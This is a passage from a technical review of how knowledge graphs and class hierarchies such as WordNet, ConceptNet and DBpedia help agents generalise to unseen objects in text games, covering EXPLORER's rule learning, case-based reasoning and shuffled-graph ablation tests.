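d(u, v) = arcosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)))

Distances become very large near the edge of the ball, so general classes can sit near the centre, close to everything, and specific objects can spread out around the edge. For example, objects at (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) are each 2.94 from the centre and 5.20 from each other, so the direct route between them is only 12% shorter than the route through the centre. On a flat page, it would be 29% shorter. Hyperbolic distance is therefore close to distance in a tree, where the only route between two branches goes through a shared ancestor.

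Nickel and Kiela measured how well the distances between embeddings recovered the class relations among WordNet's nouns. Hyperbolic embeddings with 5 numbers per noun had a mean average precision of 0.823, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.168 for ordinary embeddings with 200 numbers per noun.

Höpner and colleagues attached hyperbolic embeddings trained on WordNet to the Numberbatch vector of each object. The agent's score fell from 0.85 to 0.75 with unseen objects, and it also fell with seen objects. They don't explain the drop, but one likely reason is that the agent's network combines its inputs with ordinary sums and products, so it would have to learn the hyperbolic geometry from its rewards. The extra numbers also give each object a nearly unique label, which makes it easier to memorise individual objects. In the class method, by contrast, an apple and a pear have the same input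 at the fruit level, so the agent can't tell them apart at that level even if doing so would increase its reward in training.

Syed (2026), in *The Mechanism Matters*, reports a similar contrast in a grid world where an agent has to find a key and unlock a door. Adding features from a correct knowledge graph to the agent's input barely changed its learning score (0.43, against 0.39 without a graph), but using the same graph to block pointless actions raised the score to 0.69. According to Syed, the features helped little because they mostly repeated what the agent could already see. That may apply here too, since ConceptNet includes WordNet data and Numberbatch already reflects many of its class relations.

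### Why DBpedia and ConceptNet classes hampered learning

Höpner and colleagues also trained the residual agent with classes from DBpedia and from ConceptNet. It learned more slowly with either than with WordNet. They published training curves for this comparison but no scores with unseen objects, so it is evidence only about learning speed.

With DBpedia, the trouble came from wrongly matched objects. If a skirt and a saucepan end up in the same class, the class level learns a compromise between the wardrobe and the kitchen cupboard, and the object level has to undo it for each item separately. This harms the residual method more than plain summing, because the residual method puts more of the learning into the classes. The object level can still correct the mistake, whereas a strict rule leaves the agent no way to do so. When Syed corrupted the grid-world graph, the rule for blocking pointless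 actions also blocked 82% of the agent's opportunities to pick up the key or open the door.

The problem with ConceptNet is subtler. An object can belong to several classes, and Höpner and colleagues averaged the vectors of all of them. Suppose the vector for fruit is (1, 0) and the vector for computer brand is (0, 1). A pear that is only a fruit gets (1, 0), while an apple that belongs to both classes gets (0.5, 0.5). The network then receives quite different inputs for two objects that share a class, which defeats the class level's purpose of giving similar objects the same input. Höpner and colleagues offer this as a probable cause but didn't test it separately.

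The poor results with DBpedia and ConceptNet are at least partly due to the extraction. DBpedia might do much better with hand-checked matches, and so might ConceptNet with one sensible class per object. In this comparison, WordNet worked best of the three with simple, automatic extraction, probably because each of its entries already has a single meaning and a clear parent.

### WordCraft, and the effect of less training data

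In WordCraft, adding WordNet classes helped mainly when the items were represented by random vectors, where it improved the agent's results on both unseen goals and unseen recipes. Replacing the random vectors with GloVe vectors helped more than adding classes did. With both GloVe vectors and classes, the agent learned faster than with GloVe alone, but its final results on unseen goals were no better.

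This makes sense because few of the recipes follow class rules. When a recipe does follow one, the agent can find the rule. Höpner and colleagues looked inside a trained residual agent as it made an airplane from a bird and a machine-like item. The ninth level of the tree determined its choice, because at that level the agent identified a vertebrate and a machine as the required ingredients.

The ranking changed when Höpner and colleagues trained the agents on 10% of the goals instead of 80%. Every agent did worse, but the agent with GloVe and no classes lost the most and finished last, behind the agents with classes and random vectors. The researchers suspect that GloVe contains many accidental patterns. With few training goals, a network can rely on a feature of the vectors that happens to fit the training recipes but fails on new ones. A class offers fewer such features. The result comes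 from five seeds and one game, so it is only suggestive.

Learning behaviour for classes also gives an agent more data for each behaviour it learns. Suppose an agent practises 200 placements spread evenly over 100 objects. It practises with each object only twice, but if the objects form ten equal classes, it practises with each class 20 times. The thesis *Lost in abstraction* makes the same point about agents that learn a model of their environment, arguing that grouping states loses information but pools experience that the agent would otherwise treat as unrelated.

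Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, put this on a firmer footing. They first consider an agent without any grouping. If it acts perfectly in every situation it has met, the reward it can lose elsewhere is at most

d_unk × V_max / (1 − γ)

where d_unk is the share of time, with later steps counting for less, that it spends in situations it hasn't met, and V_max is the largest possible discounted sum of rewards. If an unseen object is in view throughout a game, d_unk is 1 for an agent that distinguishes every object. For an agent that sees only familiar classes, it can be close to 0.

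They then prove a bound for agents that do group situations, which splits the loss into two parts. One comes from treating different situations as the same, and the other from having limited experience of each group. Fewer groups reduce the second part and can increase the first. Their example is a game of "hot and cold", where an agent that has practised close to the goal has to find it from much further away. The theory isn't specifically about new objects, but the same trade-off applies. With 10% of the WordCraft goals, the agent had little experience and did better with classes. With 80%, it had enough experience to use the finer distinctions in GloVe.

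### When the classes don't match the task

Scarce data alone doesn't make classes the better choice. *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova et al., 2023) tested ways of putting away unseen household objects given only two examples for each storage place. Its 96 scenarios contain 672 unseen placements and reflect different people's preferences. For example, one person might keep light-coloured clothes in a drawer and dark ones in a closet.

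Wu and colleagues report that matching each new object to the most closely related example in WordNet's tree was right 67.5% of the time. Matching by text embeddings was right more often, 77.8% of the time with the language model RoBERTa and 83.7% with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions.

The WordNet method did worst where people sorted by attribute or function. A white shirt and a black shirt are both shirts, so WordNet's tree can't separate them. Attributes were a factor in 27 of the scenarios and functions in 24, although ordinary categories were a factor in 86. These results don't contradict the WordCraft ones, because matching a new object to its nearest example involves no training, so there is no network to pick up accidental patterns in the embeddings.

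This is also not a direct test of the residual method. An agent with an object level could learn that this particular owner's black shirt is an exception, but it would have to learn the same thing again for a black skirt. A designer can estimate beforehand how serious this problem will be by checking where the members of each class go in the training games. If most go to the same place, the agent can learn something useful at the class level. If the place depends on colour or cleanliness, the agent needs that information as well as the class.

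### Later work on abstraction

Höpner's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for knowledge-guided sequential decision-making* (2026), presents class trees as an alternative to the now usual practice of transferring knowledge through a pretrained network's weights. Other researchers also simplify an agent's state, but take the simplifications from other sources. *Ontology-Enhanced Decision-Making for Autonomous Agents in Dynamic and Partially Observable Environments* (2024) uses an ontology to turn sensor readings into general concepts, so that an agent can handle events it wasn't trained for.

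*Answer-Set-Programming-based Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on handwritten logical rules for the task. In a grid world with a locked door, the rules infer the layout of the rooms, find the shortest path to the goal and keep only the information that matters for the next subtask. They avoid the wrong matches that spoiled the DBpedia tree, but someone has to write them for each kind of environment, whereas WordNet already covers most household objects.

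Chittepu and colleagues worked with agents built on a language model, which normally processes the whole history of a game before each action. They searched automatically for short programs that update a compact summary after every step and discard the rest. In the text games ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the summaries cut the model's average input by up to 71% and 57% respectively. The success rate was 1.7 percentage points higher than with the full history (95% confidence interval −1.8 to 5.3), so the summaries reduced success little, if at all. These programs select which observations to keep and don't group objects into classes. Language models already learn about common objects such as oranges in training, so the length of the history is a bigger problem for their designers than a lack of knowledge about such objects.

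## Learning rules and extending them to WordNet categories

A class-based neural policy may have learned that fruit goes in the refrigerator, but that knowledge is spread over thousands of weights, where a designer can't read or correct it. *EXPLORER* (Basu, Murugesan and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that stores such knowledge as logical rules. A neural network explores the game, and the agent derives rules from the actions that earned points. It then uses WordNet's hypernyms to extend those rules to objects it hasn't encountered.

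### From a rewarded action to a rule

EXPLORER starts with no rules, so its neural network, an ordinary text-only agent, picks every command. If it puts an apple in the fridge and earns a point, EXPLORER stores the state, the action and the reward. It finds the objects in the text with spaCy and works out their types from the game's command templates. For example, in "insert O into S", O is an object and S is a container.

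After the episode, EXPLORER uses inductive logic programming, a family of methods that search for rules covering the positive examples and excluding the negative ones. It learns about one destination at a time. For the fridge, the positive examples are things that earned a point there, and the negative examples are things that didn't. The result might be this rule:

insert(X, fridge) ← apple(X)

The rule means that X can go in the fridge if X is an apple. The agent earns no points for opening the fridge but has to do so before it can put the apple in, so Basu and colleagues also add artificial rewards for useful preparatory steps.

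In a later episode, the agent follows the rule with a rotten apple and earns nothing. It keeps the rule but adds an exception:

insert(X, fridge) ← apple(X), not ab(X)

ab(X) ← rotten(X)

Here "ab" is short for abnormal, and "not" stands for negation as failure, so the agent treats an apple as normal unless it can show otherwise. An apple that the game describes only as "an apple" therefore still goes in the fridge, which suits games whose text may leave out an object's condition. EXPLORER accepts an exception only if it covers fewer examples than the rule.

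### How far to extend the rule

The rule for apples does not apply to an orange. But WordNet classes both as edible fruit, so EXPLORER can extend the rule by replacing apple(X) with edible_fruit(X). During a game, it adds each object's hypernyms to the list of known facts. These facts include that the orange is a citrus and an edible fruit, so the extended rule applies to it.

The difficulty is knowing where to stop. Basu and colleagues point out that apples are fruit, fruits are part of a plant and plants are living things, but a rule about apples shouldn't cover all living things. To choose a class h for a rule R, EXPLORER calculates the information gain:

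IG(R, h) = t × [log₂(p₁ / (p₁ + n₁)) − log₂(p₀ / (p₀ + n₀))]

The rule covers p₀ positive and n₀ negative examples before the agent adds the class as a condition, and p₁ and n₁ afterwards. It covers t of the positive examples both before and after. The part in brackets grows as the rule excludes more of the negative examples, and multiplying by t favours classes that keep many of the positive examples.

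Suppose putting an apple, a pear, milk or butter in the fridge has earned points, while putting bread, a shirt, a knife or a plate there has not. For simplicity, assume the only available classes are fruit, food and physical object. A rule with no condition covers all eight examples, four of them positive, so the second logarithm is log₂(4/8) = −1.

| Class | Positives covered | Negatives covered | Calculation | Gain |
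|---|---|---|---|---|
| fruit | 2 | 0 | 2 × (0 + 1) | 2.0 |
| food | 4 | 1 | 4 × (−0.32 + 1) | 2.7 |
| physical object | 4 | 4 | 4 × (−1 + 1) | 0 |

EXPLORER chooses the category "food", so the agent will now put an unseen piece of cheese in the fridge, which it wouldn't have done with the fruit rule. It will also put bread there, even though bread is one of the negative examples. It can learn an exception for bread, but that won't stop it from refrigerating crackers or rice when it first encounters them.

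A single example can also change which rule the agent learns, and so how it handles new foods. If the fourth negative example had been biscuits instead of a plate, the food rule would have covered two negatives, its gain would have dropped to 1.7, and the agent would have chosen the fruit rule.

Without negative examples, both logarithms in the formula are zero, so fruit, food and physical object all have a gain of 0 and the formula can't rank them. Basu and colleagues note that this happens, because EXPLORER learns from a handful of examples after each episode. The only remaining safeguard is a limit on how far up WordNet the agent may look. The researchers tested limits of two and three steps, and an "exhaustive" version that skips the information gain and uses every hypernym within three steps.

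### Choosing a rule, or none

Several rules can apply to the same object, so EXPLORER gives each one a confidence score. For an ordinary rule, this is the share of its uses that earned a reward, so it can't exceed 1. For an extended rule, EXPLORER adds a number that increases the closer the object and the class are in WordNet, which raises the maximum to 2. Oddly, this means an extended rule can outrank a more specific one that has never failed.

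These are some of the rules EXPLORER learned in medium games:

| Rule | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Used things go in the trash can | 1.96 |
| Headgear goes on the hat rack | 1.80 |
| Dairy products go in the fridge | 1.54 |
| Structures go in the fridge | 0.60 |

The headgear rule handles the brown cap well, whereas ConceptNet connected the cap to the hat rack only through a vague path involving heads. The rule about refrigerating structures is absurd. It may have come from a biological sense of "structure", since WordNet also uses the word in classes for parts of plants and animals. Because the rule has a low score, the agent will choose almost any other rule that fits, but it may still apply this one if nothing else does.

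The neural network chooses the action when no rule applies or when a rule leads to a command the game doesn't accept. For example, in one game no rule covers sugar, so the network chooses where to put it. EXPLORER can then learn a rule for sugar after the episode and use it in the next one.

### Results with unseen objects

Basu and colleagues generated new TWC games, so their scores aren't comparable with those from the original set. Their medium games have four or five objects in one or two rooms. Their hard games have six or seven objects in one or two rooms, or four or five objects in three or four rooms. Each agent trained for 100 episodes. The table gives the mean normalised score with unseen objects, followed by the mean number of steps out of 50.

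| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.92 (16.66) | 0.73 (37.30) | 0.30 (50.00) |
| Rules without WordNet | 0.84 (21.19) | 0.42 (46.36) | 0.63 (44.25) |
| Information gain, up to 2 steps | 0.91 (15.08) | 0.57 (40.63) | 0.79 (42.18) |
| Information gain, up to 3 steps | 0.92 (12.72) | 0.64 (37.38) | 0.78 (43.16) |
| Exhaustive, up to 3 steps | 0.91 (14.65) | 0.63 (37.07) | 0.83 (41.52) |

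In easy games, the three-step version matched the text-only agent's score and finished about four steps sooner. In hard games, the exhaustive version scored 0.83, compared with 0.30 for the text-only agent. Rules without WordNet scored 0.63, so WordNet accounts for less than half of the gain. Those rules probably helped because some of them depend on an item's condition rather than its identity; for example, a used item belongs in the trash can even if the agent has never seen that item.

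Information gain made little difference. The exhaustive version did about as well in easy and medium games and slightly better in hard ones, so the three-step limit seems to have been the main safeguard against excessive generalisation.

Basu and colleagues also tested the rules without WordNet on cooking games, where the agent follows a recipe that the game provides. The agent using these rules beat the text-only agent at all four levels, for example by 0.58 to 0.35 at the second. These games require little knowledge of new kinds of object, so the agent could manage without hypernyms.

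### What went wrong in the medium games

With unseen objects in medium games, the best rule-based version scored 0.64, below the text-only agent's 0.73. Basu and colleagues attribute this to some of the games having different but similar places to put things, such as a clothes-line instead of a clothes-drier. A rule that sends wet shirts to the clothes-drier doesn't help in a garden with only a clothes-line.

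Using WordNet to generalize the location as well as the object made the results worse. Words for locations are already fairly general, so moving even slightly up WordNet's hierarchy can group very different things. An agent that replaced "clothes-drier" with "appliance" might well put a shirt in the dishwasher.

This explanation is reasonable but incomplete, because the rules also did worse than the text-only agent in medium games with familiar objects and locations, where the best rule-based version scored 0.77 and the text-only agent 0.83. The rules without WordNet scored only 0.42 in those games, although the same method scored 0.88 in hard games with familiar objects. Something about the medium games seems to have produced bad rules even before the agent met anything new.

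The two-step version took only 23 steps on average in the medium games with familiar objects, compared with 33 for the text-only agent. Only completed games end early, so this version must have finished some games quickly and done badly in others. One would expect this from an agent that relies heavily on its rules. It is very efficient when they are right, but a bad rule can keep it from trying a better command that its neural network might have chosen. Basu and colleagues conclude that relying too much on rules and generalising heavily can be harmful, and they plan to work on when the agent should switch to the network.

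### Reusing past cases instead of writing rules

An agent can also store successful experiences instead of learning rules from them. In *Case-based Reasoning for Better Generalization in Textual Reinforcement Learning*, Atzeni, Murugesan and colleagues (2021) did this with an old four-step method: retrieve a similar case, reuse its solution, revise it if necessary, and retain what worked.

Suppose the agent once earned a point with "insert apple into refrigerator". It stored that command with a short code for the context, the part of the game state around the apple and the refrigerator. Now it is holding an orange. For each command the game will accept, the agent computes a code for the items involved and looks for the stored case with the most similar code. Similarity is the share of positions that match, so (3, 7, 1, 5) and (3, 7, 2, 5) have a similarity of 0.75. The agent ignores cases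 whose similarity is below a threshold.

If the apple case is similar enough, the agent fills in the case's template, "insert O into S", with the orange and the refrigerator. When this yields commands that the game accepts, the agent performs the one with the highest similarity. Otherwise, a neural agent chooses the action. If the action earns a point, the agent stores it with a few of the actions that led up to it.

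The codes begin as text embeddings from BERT. Training then makes the codes of two contexts more alike if reusing an action from one in the other earned a point, and less alike if it didn't. The agent learns that oranges and apples tend to need the same treatment, without ever working out that an orange is a fruit.

Converting the embeddings to short codes was important. When Atzeni and colleagues stored the full vectors instead, the memory filled with near-duplicates as training changed the network, and the average number of steps in easy games with unseen objects rose from 17 to 28.

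| Agent, unseen objects | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Text only, with cases | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| BiKE | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| BiKE, with cases | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

Cases helped at every difficulty level. Even an agent that chose at random whenever it had no suitable case scored 0.31 in hard games, more than BiKE, which uses ConceptNet and a graph of the game's state. The comparison somewhat favours the case-based agents, because Atzeni and colleagues pretrained the retrieval network on rewarded actions that another agent had collected.

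These scores are not directly comparable with EXPLORER's. The text-only agent scored 0.92, 0.73 and 0.30 in EXPLORER's unseen-object games but 0.78, 0.55 and 0.20 here, so either the games or the baselines differ considerably. For a fairer test, Basu and colleagues gave both methods BiKE as their neural agent and ran them on the same games. They report that EXPLORER did better at all levels, especially with unseen objects, but they show the comparison only as bar charts. The comparison also suggests that a neural agent that explores better can fix some of the problems in the medium games, since EXPLORER learns its rules from whatever the neural agent tries.

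Researchers have since applied the same idea to language models. *Memento* (2025) adds a bank of past cases to a language-model agent and trains only the part that retrieves them, not the language model. *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (2026) instead distils past cases into general knowledge, which is closer to what EXPLORER does.

### Readable rules and computing time

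EXPLORER runs more slowly than a neural agent because it calls a logic solver and reads and writes many files. The difference narrows as training goes on because EXPLORER needs fewer steps. For a household with a few dozen storage places, the extra time seems worth it. A person can read the list of rules, delete the one about structures and add an exception for biscuits without retraining anything. Finding the same mistakes in a network or a large memory of coded cases would take a lot of testing. The advantage shrinks as the list grows, since few people will read thousands of rules carefully.

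### Language models that write the rules

A language model can generate conditions, such as "food that spoils quickly", that don't correspond to a WordNet class. It can also generate incorrect rules, so recent systems usually test the rules with ordinary software.

*NeSyC* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025) has a language model suggest general rules about when actions work. A logic solver then scores each rule by the share of positive examples it covers minus the share of negative examples it covers. In the fridge example, food would score 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and fruit 0.5, so this method would also start by refrigerating the bread. But in *NeSyC*, the language model then gets feedback on the errors and can try a condition that WordNet doesn't offer.

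Choi and colleagues tested the system in ALFWorld, a simulated household. It completed 82.9% of tasks when the world stayed the same and 70.7% when even the conditions for actions changed unpredictably. CLMASP, a system that relies on predefined rules, completed 88.5% in the stable world but only 23.8% in the changing one. Learned rules are the better choice if the household is likely to differ from what the designer expected.

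*WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses rules to correct a language model's predictions about whether each action will succeed. The model compares its predictions with what happens and writes rules that explain the differences. The system turns the rules into short Python functions and keeps a small set that corrects as many wrong predictions as possible. The system completed 98% of 134 ALFWorld tasks after four rounds of learning.

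The system did less well in Mars, a Minecraft-like game whose rules can contradict common sense. Its average reward was 9.5 in the ordinary version and 1.3 when the terrain, means of survival and task requirements had all changed. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the system's learned rules are too narrow to capture several changes at once.

EXPLORER has to learn that fruit goes in the fridge, but the language models in these systems already have a good idea of that and mostly need rules about how the particular game works. In an ALFWorld example from *EvoBelief* (2026), an agent tried to cool a mug before going to the fridge, nothing happened, and it never recovered within its 50 decisions. With a learned rule that cooling works only at the open fridge, it finished in 10. Such a rule carries over easily to an unseen object because it applies to mugs and lettuces alike.

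*Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) organises the same sort of knowledge around objects. The agent writes a Python class for each kind of object, listing its properties and what can be done with it, and stores procedures that use those classes. After each episode, it runs the procedures to check that they are still consistent with the classes.

*HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models find such rules on their own, using a text game in which the player must work out from earlier adventures which weapon defeats which guardian. Some tasks have an exception like the rotten apple. The guardian's class determines the weapon, unless the guardian has one particular role, which always requires the same weapon. People beat the strongest model by an average of 13% on solving tasks efficiently and by 30% on stating the rule. Only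 seven people took part, and the models included small ones such as GPT-5.4-mini, so the gap with the best models of late 2026 may be smaller.

Larger models do very well when software checks their attempts. In *ALBI*, Benterki, Vain and colleagues (2026) had three models, including Claude Opus 4.6, write logic rules for 30 standard problems, and each model solved all 30. The models still solved them all when the researchers replaced the meaningful names with labels such as p1, but they needed more attempts. Popper, a conventional rule-learning program, also solved all 30 and was faster, averaging 82 seconds per problem, while the language models averaged between 334 and 1,632 seconds.

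Benterki and colleagues also encountered EXPLORER's problem with missing negative examples. In a task that had none, GPT 5.4 Pro simplified a correct rule into an incorrect one that still passed every test. Similarly, a household agent that has only seen food belong in the fridge could learn that all food belongs there. A better language model would help only if it already contained the information that some foods, such as bread, are kept elsewhere.

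## Checking that the graph caused the improvement

In the modified TWC test, adding WordNet classes raised the score with unseen objects by 0.09. WordNet's facts may not account for the whole gain, because the agent with classes also had a separate network for every level of the class tree, and extra networks can improve a score whatever information they receive.

A graph can look more useful than it is in two other ways. The embeddings may already contain the same knowledge, in which case the designer could leave the graph out. Or the graph may contain the test's answers, as ConceptNet did for the ten-object kitchen. An agent that does well there may do much worse in a home that ConceptNet doesn't describe.

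### The comparisons to run

A sensible first comparison, and the easiest, is with the same agent without the graph, trained on the same games for the same number of episodes. Both agents also need the same amount of tuning. If a researcher tries twenty learning rates for the agent with the graph and only one for the other, any improvement may just come from the tuning.

The agents with and without the graph should use the same embeddings, including any used for the graph's nodes. The nodes of TWC's automatic graph start with Numberbatch vectors, so the fair baseline there is an agent that uses Numberbatch embeddings but no graph.

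The researcher can then keep the graph network and remove the facts. An empty graph is easy to set up, but it leaves most of the network with nothing to process. A shuffled graph is closer to the real one. For example, swapping the last items of (orange, AtLocation, refrigerator) and (shirt, AtLocation, wardrobe) puts the orange in the wardrobe and the shirt in the refrigerator. One of Syed's shuffles makes ten such random swaps for every triple, and each item keeps its original number of links. An agent can still learn from this graph that refrigerators hold many things, so any advantage of the real graph must come from which things they hold.

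The shuffle has to suit the agent. The TWC agent's graph attention omits relation names, so shuffling the names would not change its input. The swaps should also stay among the places in the game, because the contextual retrieval rule would otherwise discard most of the shuffled links and leave the agent with a nearly empty graph.

Shuffling the graph after training shows whether the finished agent relies on it. Testing whether correct facts are better for learning than wrong ones requires retraining the agent with a shuffled graph. The two tests can give different results because an agent trained with a shuffled graph can learn to ignore it.

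If the real graph does no better than a shuffled one, the program may have retrieved the wrong facts. A hand-picked graph can test this, though the result should be treated as an optimistic estimate. In TWC's medium games with unseen objects, the Numberbatch agent scored 0.71 with the automatic graph and 0.84 with the hand-picked one. Both versions used the same network, so the difference must come from the triples or from chance.

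Researchers should split the results by whether the agent had the fact it needed. Suppose the graph raises the success rate from 50% to 100% for the 12.2% of TWC's object-location pairs that match a single ConceptNet triple, and changes nothing else. The average success rate then rises by only about 6 percentage points, which is easy to miss given the variation between runs. Splitting the results shows a gain of 50 points for the matched pairs and zero for the rest. An equal gain in both groups would suggest that the network or the embeddings were responsible.

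This split needs many games. IBM's five medium games with unseen objects together contain at most 15 objects to put away, and perhaps one or two of those would have a matching triple.

### Question-answering models with altered graphs

Researchers have tested question-answering models more thoroughly than agents. In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (2020), Raman, Chan and colleagues trained two models, RN and MHGRN, that combine BERT with ConceptNet. They then froze the models, altered the whole graph and measured accuracy again. The multiple-choice questions came from CommonsenseQA and from OpenBookQA, which covers elementary science.

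Some alterations were simple, such as swapping relation names between triples, linking items to the wrong partners or deleting all but ten links. Raman and colleagues also trained a program to choose implausible relation names while keeping the model's answers as accurate as possible. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Graph used in testing | CommonsenseQA, RN | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, RN | OpenBookQA, MHGRN |
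|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model trained without a graph) | 53.4 | 53.4 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Original ConceptNet | 56.9 | 57.2 | 66.8 | 68.0 |
| Relation names swapped | 53.4 | 53.4 | 67.0 | 67.3 |
| Items linked to wrong partners | 53.4 | 52.2 | 66.6 | 67.0 |
| All but ten links deleted | 52.2 | 51.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Relation names chosen by the program | 55.2 | 55.5 | 67.3 | 67.7 |
| Graph's vector replaced by zeros | 53.1 | 54.0 | 64.8 | 66.4 |

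Raman and colleagues conclude that the models don't use the graph as a person would. The OpenBookQA results support a stronger conclusion, that most of the improvement came from something other than the facts available during the test, such as an effect of the extra network on training, or chance. Deleting nearly every link made almost no difference, and even a vector of zeros preserved 58% of RN's gain and 73% of MHGRN's.

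On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, every simple alteration removed the whole gain, so those models did depend on the graph. The program's choices preserved just over half of the gain, but this is weak evidence that the model ignored the facts, because the program was rewarded for correct answers and so searched for the particular nonsense that the model handled well. The gain itself is probably inflated, because every CommonsenseQA question is based on ConceptNet.

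Raman and colleagues also asked three people to rate the graph paths that MHGRN weighted most heavily in its attention, using questions it had answered correctly. Paths from the original graph scored about 0.1 for relevance to the question, on a scale from 0 to 1. The raters agreed with each other only slightly, so the exact figure means little. Still, a high attention weight on (orange, AtLocation, refrigerator) doesn't prove that this triple caused the agent's action.

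### A model that only counts links

*GNN is a Counter?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) looked for parts of such models that could be removed without losing accuracy. The vectors for individual nodes could be removed, but the part that encodes relation types was hard to remove. The researchers then built a much simpler model that gives each link a number between 0 and 1, based on its relation and the types of node it joins, and adds up these numbers across the graph.

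Suppose an AtLocation link is worth 0.9 and a RelatedTo link 0.2. If "refrigerator" has one link of each kind to the words in a question, it gets 1.1, while "wardrobe" with a single RelatedTo link gets 0.2. The model adds each answer's link score to its score from the language model RoBERTa and picks the answer with the highest total.

The counter has about 3,000 adjustable weights, compared with 2.8 million in the graph part of QA-GNN, the best earlier model in the comparison. It answered 74.5% of CommonsenseQA questions correctly, compared with 73.4% for QA-GNN and 68.7% for RoBERTa alone. On OpenBookQA, the counter scored 70.3%, QA-GNN 67.8% and RoBERTa alone 64.8%. Even a small network fed a plain tally of each type of link reached 74.1% on CommonsenseQA.

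Counting links still uses the graph, since an answer with no links gets no points, but the results call into question the need for elaborate layers. A household agent should have to beat a similar counter that scores each container by its links to the object in hand. The TWC agent also kept the node vectors and dropped the relation names, the opposite of what Wang and colleagues did. Its node vectors may have been more useful than theirs, though, because it had no large language model to supply word meanings.

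### Random facts and noise in training

Raman and colleagues altered the graph only after training. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, also changed the facts used in training. They replaced the matching facts with random ones in five systems that add facts to models such as BERT. On Open Entity, which tests whether a system can name the type of thing a phrase refers to, the system ERNIE scored 75.3 with matching facts, 75.4 with random facts and 75.1 with random numbers instead of facts. BERT alone scored 73.6, although that figure comes from an earlier paper.

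Random numbers also produce the improvement that ERNIE shows over BERT, so comparing only those two models doesn't show that the facts caused it. Fu and colleagues suggest that the random numbers work like data augmentation, in which small changes to the training examples make them harder to memorise.

They found a partial remedy in class relations. They replaced detailed facts from Wikidata with short descriptions built with WordNet, such as that Grumpy Cat is a cat and an animal. On FewRel, a test of identifying how two named things are related, BERT scored 84.9 without facts, 87.3 with matching classes and 83.4 with random ones. Correct facts helped and wrong ones did harm, which is the pattern to hope for. On Open Entity, however, the gap between matching and random classes was less than half a point.

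### Tests on agents

No published test seems to retrain a text-game agent with a shuffled version of ConceptNet or WordNet. Syed's shuffles are similar, but they apply to a grid world with a key and a door. They also rearrange links independently, whereas the DBpedia tree mistakenly put whole groups of unrelated objects together, so testing the effect of that error would require misplacing objects in groups.

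The best equivalent, *Visual Semantic Navigation using Scene Priors* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2018), trained a vision-based agent to find objects in simulated rooms, using a graph of which objects appear together in photographs. In the kitchen, the unseen targets were a mug, an apple, a microwave and a toaster. The agent's score is the average of S × L / max(P, L) across attempts, where S is 1 if it finds the object and 0 if not, L is the length of the shortest path and P is the length of the path it took. An agent that finds the mug after walking twice as far as necessary scores 0.5, or 50%.

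Yang and colleagues retrained the agent with several versions of the graph. It scored 38.5% with the proper graph, 32.5% with every object linked to every other, and 30.1% with random links. In what appears to be the same test, an agent without a graph scored 26.1%. The agent with random links still got about a third of the 12.4-point gain, and the rest depended on having the right links. The score also fell steadily as the researchers removed relations, from 36.7% with a fifth missing to 31.5% with four fifths missing. The test used only four target objects, so the exact split is uncertain, but the results are good evidence that an agent can benefit from the content of a graph.

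Some tests on text games remove components instead of altering facts. For example, *Graph Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Natural Language Action Spaces* (2020) removed the graph of the game's state, or just its attention layers, from an agent playing *Zork I*. This shows whether a component is useful, but not whether the benefit comes from the facts or from the network that processes them.

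In *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) removed the meaning of the text itself by replacing each observation and command with a fixed random vector, so that even sentences differing by one word had unrelated vectors. Across 12 text adventures, the average normalised score was 0.25 with random vectors and 0.21 with ordinary text.

The agents trained and were scored on the same game, so they could succeed by memorising it. Gu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games*, later found that adding random codes to the ordinary text processing helped an agent keep track of where it had been. When they removed the text processing and left only the codes, the average score over six games fell from 0.36 to 0.21. Because agents can memorise, a shuffled graph may also look harmless if the researcher tests it only on familiar objects.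 An agent can memorise where apples go during training, but it can't do this for an orange it has never seen.

### Language models given graph facts

A language model may already know the answer before it receives any triples. According to *GraphWalk* (2026), earlier work found that language models could answer more than 30% of the questions in standard graph benchmarks without the graph. *GraphWalk* therefore uses random graphs with meaningless labels, so that the model can find the answers only by exploring the graph. This is a good test of whether a model can search a graph, but it can't show whether ConceptNet adds anything to what the model already knows about objects such as oranges.

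*Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) scores each answer by its source. An answer gets 1 if it comes entirely from the graph, 0.5 if the model combines the graph with its own knowledge, and 0 if it comes from the model alone. The measure shows how the system reached an answer, but the model might have given the same answer without the graph.

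The comparisons in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) address that more directly. Supplying triples raised the score by 0.81 on one-link questions but by only 0.15 on four-link questions, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. Accuracy changed by 0.003 when about half the triples came from the wrong source, so surplus facts seem to do little harm as long as the useful ones are there.

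The prompt can also distort the comparison. With a strict prompt and no triples, the model scored 0.019 out of 1, which the paper attributes to the prompt suppressing the model's own knowledge. A designer should therefore also test the model without triples using a prompt that lets it answer freely.

*The Compressive Knowledge Graph Hypothesis* (2026) describes further controls for language models that generate scientific hypotheses. One keeps the items but shuffles the relation names, and another supplies only the items. If a household agent did just as well with only the words "orange" and "refrigerator" as with the full triple, the graph would mainly be acting as a reminder.

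### Reading three published differences

Some differences between agents are small enough to be due to chance. A rough check divides the difference between two means by its standard error:

t = (m₂ − m₁) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

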